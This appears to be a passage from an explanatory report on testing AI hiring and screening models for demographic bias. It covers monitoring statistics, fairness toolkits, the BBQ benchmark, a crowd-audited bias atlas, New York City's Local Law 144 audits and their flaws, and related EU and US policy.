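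Employers should first keep a log that records, for each decision, the names of the model they requested and the model that answered, the prompt, and the rules for interpreting the answer. Facchini also recommends choosing a fixed version where possible and running a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the provider's technical identifier. A log can't reveal every change. The elite advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 increased in five weeks while the name returned with each answer stayed the same. Employers therefore need to repeat tests on a schedule as well as after announced changes.

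Detecting a change in bias takes more data than detecting a bias of the same size, because the change is the difference between two uncertain measurements. If 10% of pairs flip and the two tests use unrelated applications, detecting a 3-point change takes about 1,740 pairs in each test, twice as many as detecting a 3-point gap in a single test. Reusing the same applications usually reduces this number, because the two models will agree on many of them.

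Repeated tests also produce false alarms. An employer who tests an unbiased system every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a p-value below about 0.004 lowers that chance to 5% but takes more pairs, so confirming each alarm on new applications may take less testing.

Employers can track live outcomes by updating each group's selection rate for each job and hiring stage as decisions come in. This can reveal problems that prepared tests miss, such as those caused by new filters, a different mix of applicants or interactions between models, even if nobody has changed the main model.

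How quickly monitoring detects a gap in selection rates depends on the size of the gap. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job each month. If the system selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women, about a month of data gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If it selects 50% of the men and 47% of the women, reaching the same chance takes more than three and a half years, and by then the provider will probably have replaced the model.

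An employer can use the log to investigate a gap in selection rates. If women's selection rate falls on the day a new model is introduced, the employer can send the same logged applications to both versions, provided the old one is still available. If the decisions match, the cause is more likely to be a change in the applicants or in another part of the software. An outside auditor can also resubmit some logged applications and compare the new decisions with the recorded ones. Differences beyond the model's normal variation suggest that the auditor isn't testing the system that made the recorded decisions, though this check works only if the company hasn't altered the log.

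## What do today's auditing tools and audit laws check?

An employer that wants to test its screening software for bias can download a free toolkit, run a published set of questions or pay people to review the software's choices. If it hires in New York City, the law may also require an audit and specify the calculation. Most of these methods don't need the model's weights, but their other requirements differ.

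| Method | What it needs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkit | Decisions, each person's group and, for error rates, the correct decisions | Selection rates, error rates and gaps between groups |
| Question set | Black-box access (the questions come with groups and correct answers) | How often the model's answers match a stereotype |
| Crowd audit | Black-box access and people to judge the results | Cases that people think deserve a closer look |
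| Auditing agent | Black-box access, sometimes with the model's weights as well | Suspicious behaviour in conversations |
| New York City audit | Decisions and each person's group | Selection rates and impact ratios |

### Fairness toolkits

AI Fairness 360 (from IBM), Fairlearn (originally from Microsoft) and Aequitas are free software packages that calculate bias measures from a table of decisions. In a hiring audit, each row of the table is an applicant, with columns for the model's decision and the applicant's group. Those two columns are enough to calculate selection rates and impact ratios. To compare error rates, the auditor also needs labels showing which applicants could do the job, and employers seldom have these for the people they rejected.

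The toolkits calculate fairness measures, and the same decisions can pass on one measure and fail on another. The user has to decide which measure matters and how large a gap is acceptable.

The same calculations work for a language model that gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. If it writes a paragraph about each applicant instead, someone has to turn the paragraphs into scores first, and that step can hide a bias or add one.

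### Question sets

Researchers at New York University built BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which is the best-known question set for testing language models for bias. It covers nine attributes, including age, disability, nationality and religion. Turpin and colleagues took their questions about stereotypes from it.

Each question has two versions. The ambiguous version might describe a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old on a training course and ask who struggled with the software. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. The other version adds a sentence that provides the answer, sometimes contradicting the stereotype, to test whether the model uses the facts it is given.

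For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1),

where accuracy is the share of questions on which the model correctly declines to choose, and the second term counts only the answers that name someone. Suppose a model names someone in 100 of 1,000 questions, and 80 of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A second model names someone only 10 times but follows the stereotype every time, so its score is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

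The second model looks much better and probably is better as a chat assistant, but it could be worse for an employer whose software must pick one of two applicants. The formula also limits how well BBQ can distinguish between strong models. If two models decline to choose in 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, their scores must lie between −0.005 and 0.005, however they answer the rest. Since the questions are public, a model may also have learned the right answers during training.

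### Crowd audits

A question set covers only the situations its makers thought of. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched more widely and then asked members of the public which results mattered.

The researchers took 268 activities from a US survey that classifies what people do all day and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 combinations. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, each with a name, background and personality. The researchers measured the difference between the groups that chose an action most and least often. In one case, 25% of the very conservative characters chose to complete the census online, compared with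 100% of the characters in every other political group.

The atlas contains 506 cases with a statistically significant difference. If an attempt failed, the researchers could have the model write up to three more situations for the same combination. With four independent attempts at the 5% level, an unbiased model would produce false alarms in up to 19% of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. Chance could explain some of the cases, but not most.

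The researchers also repeated 306 cases on two models, and the groups came out in broadly the same order in 93% of cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94% on Qwen3.8-Max. But these tests reused the same characters, and some of the stereotypes may come from how GPT-5.4 described the characters, which would influence any model that played them.

Many of the cases are trivial individually, but some patterns recurred. In 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal option, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An AI assistant that assumed a real Native American or Pacific Islander user preferred the informal option might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with less evidence for a complaint. The experiment doesn't show that assistants do this, because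 it gave the model each character's group, which an assistant may have to infer.

For the crowd audit, 500 US adults saw two cases at a time and chose the one that more urgently needed review. The researchers turned their 8,010 choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a priority β and assumes that people choose case i over case j with probability

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

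A case whose priority is 0.5 higher than another's should win about 62% of their comparisons.

Individual judgements were close to random. On pairs that the researchers showed repeatedly, participants agreed 52.9% of the time, while chance would give 50%. But when combined, the choices placed 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices.

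Participants prioritized cases with high stakes and cases where everyone in a group acted alike. For race and gender, the size of the gap made almost no difference. Participants also didn't object to some stereotypes they believed. In one case, women were more likely than men to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". A case in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th out of 306.

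A crowd can point to harms that specialists overlook, but a low ranking isn't evidence that a case is harmless. The atlas covers hundreds of situations but only three attributes, so it would miss a bias based on an applicant's writing style.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies on outcome audits. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city needs an audit no more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the employer has to post a summary on its website with each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before it uses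 the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It doesn't cover an employer that weighs a model's score and an interview equally, even though the score may decide many applications. Outsiders cannot easily check how an employer weighs the two.

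Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the DCWP's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The law allows the employer to publish this figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Such a figure can also be unreliable when the group is small, and this one is based on 12 women.

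Using the median can also hide a gap. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 70/130 = 0.54.

An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many employers, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Lichtenberg reports that the city appears to tell auditors in its guidance to pool data across jobs and employers, which is how pymetrics could pass overall while failing in particular jobs. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any group making up less than 2% of the data. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it does not include error rates or paired tests.

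### What employers have published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found posted audits from only 18, or about 5%. This figure is hard to interpret because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that it doesn't use such a tool, or that it decided its tool isn't covered. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to drop the tool or reconsider whether the law applies, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones.

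For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. About half (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. These results are compatible because a full audit has up to 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8.

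Missing data make the ratios less reliable than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

In the DCWP's example of a résumé-screening tool, employers selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could range from 27% to 66%, depending on how many of the 250 were selected, and the ratio to the known white rate could range from 0.51 to 1.27.

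This is an extreme assumption. Under it, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups as the known ones are, the figure would still be 28%.

Some audits contained no information about the tool's real effects. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real decisions. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so a large enough audit of this kind will nearly always produce acceptable ratios.

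The audits of real decisions had other problems:

- Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Results for HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to come from the same analyses.
- In 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't identify the jobs for which employers used the tool.
- In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's definition, which compares every group with the most selected one.
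- Some reported selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

Any fairness toolkit can correctly divide one rate by another, so these failures come from auditing practice as well as the law. Auditors told other researchers they had trouble getting the data they needed. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when most applicants' groups were unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

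Old audit results are also hard to find because some employers replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, which would let outsiders compare a tool's results over time.

### Enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study. New York State's Comptroller later reviewed the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at 32 companies in which the department had found one problem. The department waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls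 never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, a research and analytics division and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits and fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it wouldn't produce results for each job, because the law doesn't require them.

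### Europe, Colorado and Washington

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Its makers will have to examine their training data for bias and complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some organizations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's rights. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, these organizations must identify the groups at risk and arrange ways to correct mistakes, but the Act only encourages them to involve those groups. The Act covers more of a system's life than New York's law does, but it doesn't prescribe an impact ratio.

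These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For hiring and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The same amendment may make outcome audits easier. European privacy law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, so a company may have no lawful way to compare outcomes across ethnic groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

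Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has since delayed it. The original version required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. It also required businesses that use these systems to assess their impact every year, which an employer could not have done just by publishing impact ratios.

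US federal policy is moving away from impact ratios. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). An employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A challenger would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that a less harmful alternative would work equally well.

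An outcome audit alone can't meet that standard, so experiments such as paired tests would become more important. Running a second model on the same applications could show whether a smaller gap was possible. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, so its effect on private lawsuits is uncertain.

The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the agency also voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. Those reports covered employees rather than applicants, so losing them doesn't directly prevent an audit of hiring software. But New York City uses the federal reports to define the groups in its audits, and it may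 now have to write its own list.

### Who gets to look

Anyone with an account at an AI company can run paired tests and question sets on its public models. Facchini's tests required only an account. Such audits can change products. Alexander and colleagues point out that companies making face-analysis software reduced disparities after a public audit named the companies. But outsiders with only an account can't see an employer's prompts, filters, cutoffs or decisions.

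Some AI companies give a few outside safety evaluators closer access, such as the chance to test a model before its release. The companies choose the evaluators, who mostly look for dangerous abilities and deception. The evaluators test the AI company's model, not the hiring system an employer has built around it.

Records of real decisions are the hardest to get. Bommasani and colleagues could examine pymetrics position by position only because the company volunteered its data. They acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. According to Lichtenberg, they want a legal way to get such data, similar to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to share data with academic researchers.

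One argument for wider access is that, under Local Law 144, the employer or vendor hires the auditor and supplies the data. Gerchick and colleagues cite a concern that auditors could select data or models that give favourable results. An independent researcher with the underlying records could repeat the calculation, analyse each job separately and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Companies can object that access would expose trade secrets. This is a weak reason to withhold data on hiring decisions, because an outcome audit doesn't need the model's code or weights. It is a stronger reason to withhold the model, although pymetrics let Wilson and colleagues read its source code and publish an audit without making the code public.

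Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Applications contain personal details, and removing names may not be enough when a job, a date and an unusual career identify someone. A company could let researchers run their analysis on company computers and take away only totals. But even totals can reveal details about people in very small groups, so the researchers may have to withhold some of the intersectional results that are most important to an audit.

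The security objection applies mainly to white-box access. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them indefinitely and remove its safeguards, and applicants who learn exactly which traits a screening model rewards can imitate those traits. Giving auditors controlled access on the company's computers reduces these risks, but auditors must still be able to bring test cases the company hasn't seen.

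Organizations that buy AI systems can secure access for auditing through their contracts, without waiting for a new law. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies' contracts include rights to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing. A private employer could demand the same rights before buying a screening model, when it still has leverage over the vendor.
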